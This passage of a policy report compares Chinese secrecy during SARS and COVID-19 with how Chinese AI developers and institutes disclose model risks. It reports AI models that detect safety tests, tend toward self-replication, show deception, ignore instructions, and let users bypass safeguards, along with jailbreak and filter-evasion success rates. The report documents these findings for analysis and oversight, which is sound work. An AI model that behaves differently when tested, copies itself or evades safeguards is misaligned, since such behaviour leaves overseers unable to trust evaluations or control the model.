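China's health ministry and secrecy administration issued a list of secrets in public health work in 1990 and replaced it in 1996, according to Human Rights in China's *Selected State Secrets Regulations on Relevant Data* (2013). ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS* reported that the 1996 version made "highest level infectious diseases" secret from the first case until the day officials announced them. The political scientist Yanzhong Huang described a broader rule in the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), under which any outbreak was a state secret until the ministry, or a body it had authorised, made it public.

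The highest legal class of disease contains only plague and cholera, so if the rule covered only that class, it did not literally apply to SARS. A doctor in Guangdong would still have been unwise to rely on this argument, since anyone who spoke before the ministry did risked prosecution for leaking state secrets.

The list applied to an outbreak even if no one had classified it. If one of today's secrecy scopes included AI accidents, it would bind the ministry in case 4 in the same way.

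### The Guangdong report of January 2003

Health experts visited the city of Heyuan on 2 January 2003 and diagnosed a viral infection. The US Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak* notes that a local news site dismissed the virus as a rumour a week later. A joint team from the ministry and the province then investigated more cases in Zhongshan and sent its report to the provincial health bureau on 27 January.

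According to Huang, the report was marked "top secret", and for three days no official authorised to open it was available. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals, but most health workers were away for the Chinese New Year. The marking also stopped Guangdong's health officials from discussing the disease with other provinces or with neighbouring Hong Kong. When a military hospital in Beijing admitted northern China's first patient on 2 March, its doctors knew very little about the illness.

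Time magazine described the document differently. It reported that the envelope was marked *neibu*, which it translated as "top secret", but the word means "internal", and Chinese secrecy lists treat internal information as a separate category below state secrets. Time also reported that the document called the disease highly infectious and recommended isolation, masks and goggles, whereas Huang wrote that it did not mention signs of serious contagion or call for rigorous precautions. If Time was right, officials withheld advice that could have protected hospital staff. By the end of February, nearly half of the 900 patients in the provincial capital, Guangzhou, were health workers.

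The first report to the World Health Organization (WHO) came on about 7 February, according to Huang, but WHO's chronology records a report of 305 cases on 11 February, the day Guangdong held its first press conferences. Other governments therefore waited 11 to 15 days for the report after the experts sent in their findings. By then people in Guangzhou were already texting each other about a "deadly flu".

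Public health law was an obstacle as well as secrecy law. The infectious disease law of 1989 did not list atypical pneumonia, so local officials had no legal duty to report it. The law also barred provinces from announcing an epidemic until the ministry authorised it. A further rule made the national disease control centre (China CDC) the only lawful holder of virus samples, and researchers from other institutions who travelled to Guangdong returned without any. On 18 February, after examining just two samples, the centre's chief virologist wrongly announced that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium. A similar monopoly on testing a dangerous AI model could lead to the same sort of mistake, because nobody else could check the result.

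### Jiang Yanyong and the dismissals of April

The province's propaganda office stopped news coverage again on 23 February, shortly before the annual session of the national legislature. Beijing's city authorities concealed the extent of the outbreak even from the Party leadership. The army ran 16 of the capital's 175 hospitals and did not give the health ministry their figures until mid-April. WHO's experts had to wait eight days after arriving to visit Guangdong, and another week to inspect Beijing's military hospitals.

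In early April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, told reporters that SARS was under control and that Beijing had only 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at the army's 301 Hospital, wrote to two television stations accusing Zhang of lying. Jiang said one military hospital alone had 60 SARS patients, seven of whom had died. Neither station used the letter, but Time published the story on its website on 9 April.

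The Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, warned officials on 17 April not to conceal cases. Three days later Zhang and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts, and the city's official case count rose from 37 to 339. By the end of May, the authorities had disciplined nearly 1,000 officials over their handling of the epidemic.

Nobody prosecuted Jiang for the letter, although the authorities could easily have treated unpublished figures from military hospitals as secret. They detained him the following year over a letter about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. He probably escaped punishment in 2003 because the leadership had accepted his account within two weeks, and an engineer at an AI laboratory could not count on the leadership doing the same.

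### What China changed after SARS

On 12 May 2003 the government issued regulations on public health emergencies. Hospitals had to report a suspected emergency to the county health department within two hours, and provincial governments had to pass reports on to the health ministry within one hour. A separate ministry order forbade anyone to conceal, delay or falsify reports, or to tell others to do so.

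In early 2004 China also launched an online system that let hospitals report cases directly to the national centre. It was meant to bypass the local officials who had delayed news of SARS. The legislature revised the infectious disease law later that year.

Officials also relaxed some secrecy rules. In 2005 the secrecy administration declassified the death tolls of natural disasters, and from 2008 national regulations required agencies to publish emergency warnings. But those regulations had large gaps. *Circumventing Transparency* (2018) identified secrecy scopes and directives requiring prior approval as two of the main ways agencies avoided disclosure. The status of the 1996 list of health secrets is also unclear. Human Rights in China could not establish it in 2013 because such lists were themselves classified.

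Police kept their powers to act against rumours throughout the SARS outbreak. On the day the government issued its emergency regulations, a Beijing newspaper warned that people who spread rumours about the disease could face up to five years in prison. Police had investigated 107 cases of rumours sent by phone or over the internet.

The main international reform was the revised International Health Regulations, which WHO's member states adopted in 2005 and which took effect in June 2007. Under Article 6, a government must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be a public health emergency of international concern. To decide this, officials answer four questions:

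1. Is the impact on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO. The 24-hour deadline runs from the assessment, not from the first case, so a government that is slow to assess an outbreak does not breach it. The regulations partly make up for this by letting WHO act on unofficial reports and ask a government to verify them. The government must give an initial reply within 24 hours, but there is no penalty if it doesn't.

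### Wuhan in December 2019

In 2019, China seemed well prepared for another coronavirus. *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better* (Yang, 2026) describes a national exercise that July in which officials practised reporting and tracing an imported infection. That spring, Gao Fu, the head of China CDC, said he was very confident that nothing like SARS would happen again.

The online reporting system failed at the first step, and Gao learned of the outbreak from social media on 30 December instead. Changhao (2025) wrote in *April 2025*, a newsletter on China's legislature, that people in Hubei province's health system had either failed to report the virus promptly or obstructed others from reporting it. Yang explained that local disease control centres answered in practice to their own health commissions and governments. The software let the centres bypass those officials,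 but the officials still controlled the centres' budgets and their staff's careers.

Foreign governments learned about the outbreak in stages:

| Date | In China | Abroad |
|---|---|---|
| 27 December 2019 | A commercial laboratory finds a coronavirus related to SARS | No news |
| 30 December | Wuhan's health commission alerts hospitals; the doctor Li Wenliang warns colleagues | An online disease alert service picks up the leaked notices |
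| 31 December | Wuhan announces 27 cases | WHO's China office finds the announcement online |
| 3 January 2020 | The National Health Commission restricts samples and information | WHO receives an answer to its request of 1 January |
| 9 January | Officials announce a new coronavirus | WHO praises the speed of the work |
| 11 January | A Shanghai team publishes the genome | Laboratories begin designing tests |
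| 13 January | Wuhan reports no new cases | Thailand confirms the first case outside China |
| 20 January | Officials confirm that the virus spreads between people | Other countries step up screening |

Accounts differ on who told WHO about the COVID-19 outbreak. The news digest Chinascope repeated a report that the National Health Commission informed WHO on 31 December 2019. According to WHO's later timeline, its staff found Wuhan's public statement themselves and then asked for details. Chinese officials took two days to reply, longer than the International Health Regulations allow unless the officials had already acknowledged the request.

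### The reprimand of Li Wenliang

Li, an eye doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital, told former classmates in a private chat group on 30 December that seven people had SARS. Screenshots spread within hours. On 3 January the police called him in and made him sign a letter of reprimand, which accused him of making untrue statements that had seriously disturbed social order. He later caught the virus from a patient and died on 7 February.

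The Wuhan police's letter reprimanding Li Wenliang cited the law on public order, not the state secrets law. Li had said the disease was SARS. It was actually caused by a close relative of the SARS virus, so his warning was roughly correct, but the police treated it as a false rumour. In March 2020 central investigators found the reprimand improper, and the Wuhan police withdrew it and apologised.

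This may be a more realistic risk for AI laboratories than a secrets charge, because first reports of an accident are often wrong in some detail. An employee who told friends that a model had "escaped", when it had only reached a server it was not supposed to use, could face the same accusation as Li.

### Samples, the genome and the papers

On 3 January 2020 the National Health Commission sent laboratories a notice about samples from the outbreak. U.S. Right to Know's *Beijing ordered destruction of early coronavirus samples, secret memo shows* published the full text. Laboratories that already held samples had to hand them over to designated institutions or destroy them on the spot. No institution or individual could release relevant information without authorisation, and the commission threatened to deal severely with anyone who disobeyed.

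U.S. Right to Know, an advocacy group that strongly criticises the Chinese response, relied on a machine translation, so the exact wording may be inaccurate. Biosafety, the commission's stated reason, plausibly explains the order on samples, because an ordinary hospital laboratory should not keep a dangerous virus, but it does not explain the ban on releasing information. Anonymous American intelligence officials said the destruction of samples had made the virus's origin harder to trace, though they warned against overstating its significance.

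The commission's notice also applied to private firms. According to Chinascope, the Chinese magazine Caixin reported that hospitals had sent samples to commercial sequencing companies, and that officials told one company to destroy what it had. These companies most resemble the developer in case 1, because they made an alarming discovery during ordinary business. Although nobody had classified the discovery, an instruction from the health authorities was enough to stop them from sharing it.

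State laboratories had sequenced the virus by about 2 January. On 5 January a team in Shanghai under the virologist Zhang Yongzhen finished its own sequence and reported it to the authorities. Zhang's Australian collaborator Edward Holmes posted it online on 11 January with Zhang's consent. The next day officials ordered Zhang's laboratory to close for "rectification" without publicly explaining why. China shared official sequences with WHO at about the same time. The Chinese *Guidance for Corona Virus Disease 2019* gives the government's version, in which scientists identified the virus on 8 January and quickly submitted its genome to WHO.

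An earlier warning reached the United States on 28 December but went unnoticed. A researcher at a state institute in Beijing submitted a nearly complete sequence of the virus to GenBank, a public database run by the American government. The database's staff asked for missing technical details, received no answer and never published the entry. A foreign AI safety institute could similarly overlook a test report that arrived through a routine channel without an explanation.

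Controls on publication lasted well beyond the emergency. In the spring of 2020, notices on the websites of two Chinese universities required extra checks on papers about the virus's origin. The university's academic committee had to check a paper first, then the education ministry, then a task force under the State Council, before the researchers could send it to a journal. The universities soon deleted the notices.

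### The information still missing in 2025

In its second assessment, published in June 2025, WHO's scientific advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that the available evidence favoured natural spillover from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. WHO had asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold at Wuhan's markets, and information on the work and safety conditions at the city's laboratories. China had shared none of this with WHO or the group.

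In a 2026 *Nature* comment that UNMC reposted, 23 of the 27 original members of WHO's advisory group SAGO wrote that the origin of SARS-CoV-2 could not be known with certainty until more data arrived. In March 2023 the group examined newly released genetic data that China CDC had collected at Wuhan's Huanan market three years earlier. WHO's *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* describes the data as further evidence of susceptible animals at the market.

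The missing laboratory records are the closest match to AI incident records, because they concern safety inside particular institutions and publishing them could embarrass those institutions or the state. Foreign scientists could use the genome to make a test, and publishing it did not assign blame to anyone. If AI information follows the same pattern, Chinese authorities may well share a technical description of a dangerous capability but refuse to explain how an accident happened.

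### The case for China's response

China was much faster in 2020 than in 2003. Canadian and American laboratories were the first to publish the SARS virus's genome, about five months after the first known case. With COVID-19, a Chinese team published the genome about five weeks after the first patients in the official record fell ill. On 9 January, WHO (2020) called the preliminary identification of the virus "a notable achievement". Three days later, the agency said in *Novel Coronavirus* (2020) that it was reassured by the quality of the investigation and by China's commitment to share information regularly.

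WHO's praise is weak evidence, however, because WHO depended on China's cooperation and had good reason to be polite in public. In June 2020 the Associated Press published extracts from internal meetings held that January, in which WHO staff complained that they were getting too little information. One official said that China sometimes gave them information only 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

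The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up in 2020, took a more balanced view. It found that doctors in Wuhan quickly spotted the unusual pneumonia, but that local and national authorities in China could have acted more forcefully in January. It was equally critical of other countries. After WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January, many governments waited to see what would happen, and the panel called February 2020 a lost month. An earlier warning would therefore have helped only governments that were ready to act on it.

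Honest error also caused part of the delay. According to Yang, officials and experts in Wuhan had plenty of clinical and genetic data by New Year's Eve. They assumed that patients had caught the virus from animals at the market and underestimated the possibility that people were infecting each other. People who test AI models could just as easily misread an early sign of danger, and a law requiring them to report dangers would not prevent that.

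### Classification, career incentives and control of publication

Formal classification caused clear harm in 2003. It plausibly explains why nobody opened the Guangdong report for three days or warned Hong Kong, though doubt about the *neibu* marking weakens even this example. No published document shows that anyone classified the COVID-19 outbreak as a state secret. An old secrecy list may still have applied, but officials did not need it to withhold information.

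Local officials' incentives explain more. A mayor or hospital director who reports an outbreak faces immediate, certain trouble, while one who waits may find that the outbreak goes away. Huang argued that officials at all levels distorted what they told their superiors because any mishap could lose them a promotion. The dismissals of 2003 may have made this worse, because they also taught officials that they would be held responsible for an outbreak in their area. Career incentives best explain the delay before 30 December 2019, during which the national authorities did not yet know there was a problem.

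After that date, the main obstacle was the national government's control over publication. It knew about the outbreak and had the genome within days, and it chose who could speak. The infectious disease law supported this control by allowing only the national health authorities, and any provinces they authorised, to announce epidemics. Wuhan's mayor complained on state television in late January that he could not release information without authorisation.

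The ministry in case 4 might therefore still lack permission to speak even if the secrecy administration confirmed that the accident was not a secret.

### The 2025 revision of the infectious disease law

China's legislature revised the infectious disease law in April 2025, and the changes took effect in September. Wang Hesheng, then head of the national disease control administration, had told legislators in 2023 that COVID-19 had exposed weaknesses in monitoring and early warning. The revised law covers sudden outbreaks of unknown origin, so the duty to report now applies to a new disease even before it is listed.

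Under Article 45, hospitals must report such an outbreak online within two hours. Article 49 gives the local disease control centre another two hours to verify the report and pass it on. The local disease control department must then immediately inform its own government, the health authorities one level up and the national authorities at the same time. A city government can no longer lawfully delay telling higher authorities while it decides what to do.

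Article 50 forbids anyone to interfere with reporting, and officials who do so face disciplinary action. Article 51 offers rewards for early reports and protects people whose reports turn out to be false alarms. Article 57 lets even county departments publish information about local outbreaks, which they must do promptly and accurately. A second law, on public health emergencies, followed in September 2025. It allows county governments to bypass their immediate superiors when reporting, according to China Daily's *China adopts new law to enhance public health emergency response capacity* (2025).

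These rules respond to what went wrong in Wuhan, but they might not have protected Li. Article 51 covers people who report an outbreak, and Li wrote to his classmates, not to a disease control centre. Article 111 provides for fines of up to 1,000 yuan for individuals who deliberately invent or spread false information about an epidemic, and the police can still use the public order law. Yang argued that the leadership had treated the failures of 2020 as technical and administrative weaknesses and left the political incentives behind them largely in place.

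The revised law's reporting chain also ends in Beijing. Its chapter on reporting does not mention WHO or foreign governments, and Article 19 only encourages international exchange and cooperation. China's duty to notify other countries still comes from the International Health Regulations.

Chinese law could easily extend to AI the protection that the epidemic laws give to false alarms. A developer that warns a ministry about its own model has no comparable assurance that it won't be punished for an honest mistake. A similar clause for warnings sent abroad would help more, but the epidemic laws contain none to copy.

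### How far an AI accident resembles an epidemic

Cases found abroad indicated that the outbreak in Wuhan was much larger than Chinese officials had reported. On 17 January 2020, when China had reported about 45 cases, researchers at Imperial College London estimated that Wuhan had had about 1,700 by 12 January. They based the estimate on three infected travellers, two in Thailand and one in Japan. About 3,300 people a day flew abroad from Wuhan's airport, which served 19 million people, and the researchers assumed that each infection would be detectable for about ten days. Roughly one case in 575 would therefore be detected abroad, so three cases implied about 1,700 in the city.

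Nobody could do this calculation for an accident inside an AI laboratory. If an unreleased model deceived its testers or broke out of a restricted computer system without reaching the internet, no evidence would cross the border. The Chinese government gave way in 2003 under pressure from foreign travel warnings, Jiang's letter and patients in other countries, and all of these might be absent in case 4. Officials would therefore find an AI accident easier to conceal than an epidemic and have less reason to fear that someone else would announce it first.

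A dangerous AI test result would also have fewer potential whistleblowers than SARS did. Thousands of doctors, nurses and relatives saw SARS patients, and in one survey about 41 per cent of city residents had heard of the disease through unofficial channels. Only a dozen engineers might know about the test result, all bound by confidentiality agreements with the same employer.

Being companies could make developers either more or less willing to disclose risks. A company does not depend on the Party for promotion as a mayor does, and one with foreign customers may want a reputation for honesty. But it has a product to sell and competitors to worry about, and it depends on the government for licences. The sequencing companies of 2020 obeyed the health authorities even though their information could have saved lives abroad.

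Sharing an AI finding can also do more harm than sharing a genome did. Laboratories everywhere needed the coronavirus genome to make tests and vaccines, and the virus was already spreading. A full record of how a model helped someone design a pathogen might be more useful to an attacker than to a health ministry. Officials would have a better reason to restrict that record than they had to silence Zhang or Li, and outsiders would find it harder to tell whether that reason was genuine.

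The comparison fits best when an AI system has already left the laboratory. If an agent from a Chinese company damages servers in several countries, as in case 2, each victim holds part of the evidence, and foreign investigators can compare what they find. They can also examine a published model as freely as doctors in Bangkok could examine a patient from Wuhan. Other information about AI risks is more likely to be withheld, like the Wuhan laboratory records that WHO still lacks, than shared, like the viral genome that reached foreign governments in January 2020.

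## What Chinese developers and laboratories have told foreign audiences

Foreign readers can find many Chinese papers on the dangers of AI models, often in English. Most come from state-backed institutes and universities, which mainly tested models that were already available. The companies that build the models publish much less about dangers, although they freely share weights and technical details. This pattern helps test whether secrecy law explains Chinese silence about AI risks, because the law puts heavier duties on state institutes than on private firms.

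### The Shanghai laboratory's risk reports

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a state-backed institute, and Concordia AI, an independent social enterprise that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. The framework sets red lines, which mark unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger precautions. Testers use these lines to place each model in a green, yellow or red zone. They consider the setting where people use the model, the people or faults that could set off harm, and the abilities that would make the harm possible.

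Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied these thresholds to recent models in seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, AI research without human control, deception, self-replication and collusion. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Some reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, reached the yellow zone for deception or self-replication. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. This is a milder version of the finding in case 1, published by a state-backed institute.

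The laboratory's update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), used more complex cyberattack scenarios but covered only five areas, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. Legal caution may have played a part, since officials could treat detailed biological results as important data, but that would not explain why collusion was also omitted. The laboratory and Concordia AI also kept red lines for biological and chemical risks in the second version of their framework, published in July 2026 (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026).

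Other Chinese researchers have published more specific findings, and Concordia AI summarised several of them in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. In one experiment, the Shanghai laboratory gave AI agents a plausible reason to copy themselves, such as a surge in demand or a cut in their computing resources. Over half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication.

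Another group, from three Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton, tested whether AI models that design proteins would reproduce harmful sequences despite their safety filters. The researchers used 429 toxins and viral proteins, and their attacks succeeded up to 70 per cent of the time. Foreign co-authors worked on this study of dangerous capabilities in biology, one of the most sensitive fields under Chinese data rules.

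The Shanghai laboratory also helped build PACEbench, a test of whether models can break into realistic computer networks. AI Safety in China reported in late 2025 that seven leading models carried out some simple attacks but did much worse on networks with several machines. None got past real defences such as a web firewall. The researchers concluded that models did not yet pose a significant threat in real attacks, but newer models have made that conclusion out of date.

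*ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, February 2026) added another system for evaluating frontier risks. The researchers work at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and related bodies.

Foreign governments have probably learned more from these publications about Chinese testing methods than about hidden dangers, because foreign institutes could usually run similar tests themselves. The researchers' employers may have reviewed the papers before publication but had little reason to classify such results.

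### Risk ratings without names

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, has tested Chinese models since 2024. In 2025 it assessed 15 open-source coding models: nine from Alibaba, four from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable".

AI Safety in China reported that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and that 9.5 per cent of outputs could do real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced attack prompts and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

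CAICT did not name the companies behind most of its results, according to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI. A foreign government could learn that two of the 15 models were high risk, but not which two. Since the models were open, it could test all 15 itself, but knowing the two names would have saved it time and money.

Secrecy law might explain the missing names, because naming the weakest models would help attackers choose one. A more ordinary explanation is that CAICT needs the companies' goodwill. It recruits participants with the help of an industry alliance, and for its 2026 tests it invited companies to register and offered certificates to those assessed. Few companies would volunteer if they expected a public "high risk" label. CAICT has named a model when the result was less damaging. With the financial technology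 company Ant Group, it reported that 6 per cent of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories.

Some Chinese test results would be of limited use abroad even with names attached. CAICT observed that Chinese evaluations concentrate on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intent. A foreign AI safety institute concerned about biological weapons, for example, will learn little from a score for political content.

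### What developers publish about their own models

DeepSeek published an unusually thorough safety analysis of R1 in a September 2025 *Nature* paper. It rated the model's own safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's, and reported better results when an external risk control system filtered the model's answers. Tse and colleagues cited the paper as evidence that better reasoning makes misuse more practical if users can get around a model's safeguards, and that further training can weaken those safeguards. DeepSeek had released R1's weights in January, so users had been able to download the model for eight months before *Nature* published the analysis.

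Chinese developers usually publish safety results late or not at all. The American research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the other 13 had some disclosure but no result that it could match to the model.

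The percentage probably makes the companies look somewhat worse than they are, because it counts a small model from 2021 the same as a leading model from 2026, and because a company that releases many versions of one product may test only the main one. A comparable count for American developers would also help put the figure in context. Even so, nine models in nearly six years is very few, and that count includes safety results of every kind, not only findings of dangerous capability.

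### GLM-5.3, the closest precedent

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would withhold the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks while it strengthened safety controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Selected security partners got access first, in controlled settings. The AI governance researcher Gabriel Wagner said he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had previously given safety as a public reason for delaying open weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Wagner was not fully independent of Z.ai, since his employer, Concordia AI, later wrote a risk management guide with the company.

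Z.ai published detailed scores in its model card, *GLM-5.3*. The model scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, slightly above the American models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, which tests the harder task of exploiting flaws, GLM-5.3 solved 130 of 869 tasks when it had six hours for each, compared with 39 for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and 293 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

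In an unusually frank admission, Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected". Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that the company had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks, but both can be true if the training worked better than planned.

Z.ai has made disclosures similar to those the state-backed laboratory in case 3 wants to make. It said publicly that a model whose weights it had not yet released could find software flaws. It also opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. There is no sign that Chinese officials punished it for either disclosure. However, Z.ai is a private company, it was about to publish the weights, and the commerce ministry had not yet proposed to restrict AI-assisted vulnerability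 discovery.

The disclosure was also good advertising, because Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders and a high score on a hacking test suggests to customers that it is good at security work. The model card contains no results from the safety evaluation that delayed the release. Outsiders can see how capable the model was, but not which results would have led Z.ai to keep the weights private.

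### Promises to test and disclose

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, with thresholds for risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised to be open about how they applied the framework, but they could withhold sensitive commercial information and give the details to trusted bodies such as their own governments. A Chinese company could therefore meet much of its commitment by reporting to the Chinese government.

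Z.ai still had not published a framework of its own in June 2026, when reviewers assessed it for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The guide by Tse and colleagues came out in November, 21 months after the Seoul deadline. Three of its eight contributors came from Z.ai and the rest from Concordia AI.

The guide is stricter about open models than about closed ones because developers cannot monitor how people use open models. It recommends that developers test what an attacker could get out of a model by retraining it, as well as how the original behaves. A model in the yellow zone should first go only to vetted researchers or be available only through an interface, and one in the red zone should not be released until it passes a new evaluation.

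If Z.ai follows this advice, foreign researchers will learn more about its models before release. But the guide does not commit Z.ai to any of its recommendations. The governance chapter discusses serious incident reports only as a requirement of the EU's code of practice, and does not recommend that developers warn foreign governments.

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, made similar promises in December 2024 through the industry alliance that works with CAICT. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks and be more transparent. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and a company that breaks them risks little more than criticism.

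### How Chinese companies score in an international index

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for AI safety, grades nine leading developers. For its summer 2026 index, it gathered evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six fields. Seven independent experts graded the companies in the fields they knew, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A).

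| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Risk assessment | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B- | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B- | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | F | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D- | F | F |

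The three Chinese companies share little, but so do some companies that Chinese secrecy law does not bind. The American company xAI received the same grade for information sharing as Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, and the French company Mistral received the same grade as DeepSeek. These grades are only a rough measure of openness about risk, because they also cover matters such as lobbying and whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence.

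Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud did better on current harms than on risk assessment. The current harms category draws heavily on outside safety benchmarks, while risk assessment depends more on what companies disclose about their own tests, so the two companies' models may be safer than their publications suggest. The reviewers also credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about misalignment, a model's tendency to act against its developer's intentions. The institute acknowledged that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or discloses too little about them.

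Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's 35-question survey, which included three questions on the internal use of models and six on outside testing before release. The institute published the answers in full. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not reply, but neither did xAI or Mistral.

### Foreign tests that needed no permission

Foreign testers have been able to assess Chinese models without waiting for their developers to become more open. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing it 22 days later. In its summary, CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its ability in cyber tasks was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, then four months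 old.

The American testers also examined how well the model resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safeguards. CAISI added that anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can bypass its safeguards. The developer's refusal scores for such a model are therefore less useful to a foreign government than a test of what the model can do without safeguards.

In October 2026 the security research firm Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed three of 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions, which is a more useful warning for a company planning to use GLM-5.3 as an agent than any score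 on Z.ai's model card.

Chinese developers also test one another's models. Z.ai's model card lists CyberGym scores of 83.3 per cent for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, 80.0 for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and 78.5 for Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. A foreign official could therefore learn about the hacking abilities of three companies' models from a competitor's sales material.

Outside tests can still miss dangers, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would for a customer. In *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Constantin (2026) reported, citing Neo Research, that DeepSeek V4 Pro and an earlier Kimi model could tell when someone was evaluating them. This weakens both Chinese and foreign test results, but a developer with records of real use is better placed to notice if a model behaves differently outside tests.

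### Incidents, unreleased models and internal use

Incident records are the largest gap. Leading Chinese developers do not appear to have published a full account of an accident involving one of their own models. Some records should exist, because a Chinese standards committee issued guidelines in September 2025 for grading AI security incidents on four levels and reporting significant ones to regulators. The regulators do not have to publish these reports. Data law may discourage companies from publishing incident logs, but it would not normally stop them from publishing a short summary without names.

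Developers also rarely publish dangerous-capability results before release. GLM-5.3 is the clearest exception, but the public learned of the danger only two weeks before the weights were due to be released. Chinese companies have published even less about how they use unreleased models internally, for example to write code or help with research, and foreign testers cannot provide that information.

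DeepSeek may know more about its models' risks than it has published. In September 2025 the South China Morning Post quoted an anonymous source as saying the company had tested its models for frontier risks, including self-replication and cyberattacks. The claim is plausible, since other Chinese laboratories run such tests on DeepSeek's models. But it comes from one unnamed person, and nobody outside DeepSeek can check which models the company tested or what it found. So it is not good evidence that DeepSeek is hiding an alarming result, or that the law prevents it from publishing one.

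The same problem affects any study of what companies publish. When a developer publishes no biological test, outsiders cannot tell whether it never ran one, found nothing worrying, withheld the result on a lawyer's advice, or gave it privately to a government. Publications also don't reveal which studies researchers never proposed because they expected a refusal.

### Do state-backed laboratories publish less?

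The organisations with the heaviest secrecy duties do not appear to publish the least about AI risks, which suggests that law is not the main barrier. Among them, the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and the Beijing institute all published work on dangerous capabilities between July 2025 and February 2026. By comparison, the nine companies that SemiAnalysis studied published safety results for 31 models in nearly six years.

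This comparison somewhat favours the state institutes, because research papers are their main product, while companies earn their money from models and services. An institute also risks less when it exposes a weakness in someone else's model. The fairest test would compare what each group has disclosed about its own unreleased models, but neither has disclosed enough to make that possible.

A different version of the legal explanation could still be true. Private companies may fear vague laws more than state institutes do, because a state institute can ask its superiors what it may publish, while a private company cannot demand a ruling. Official backing may also protect an institute if its results embarrass someone.

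Fear of prosecution is hard to accept as the main reason Chinese developers withhold safety results, given what they do publish. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report for a US congressional commission, found that China's leading laboratories have, with some exceptions, published model details openly. Source code and detailed hacking results are closer to what Chinese rules list as sensitive than a table of refusal rates is, so a developer that mainly feared prosecution would hold back the code and hacking results first. Z.ai published its hacking scores but left out the results of its safety evaluation.

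This reasoning applies best to published models and ordinary test scores. The law could still be the main obstacle to sharing incident logs or a full report on a pathogen, where the legal risk is much greater. Most of the publications also predate the October 2026 export proposals. Published work would remain exempt, but developers may become more careful about what they publish.

### Other reasons for silence

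Commercial embarrassment explains more than commercial secrecy about what a company withholds when it already gives away its weights. A poor safety result can drive away customers, especially foreign banks or governments that already distrust Chinese software. A company with this concern would publish a high hacking score, which security customers may like, but not an account of its agent deleting somebody's files. The same concern gives CAICT a reason to leave out names.

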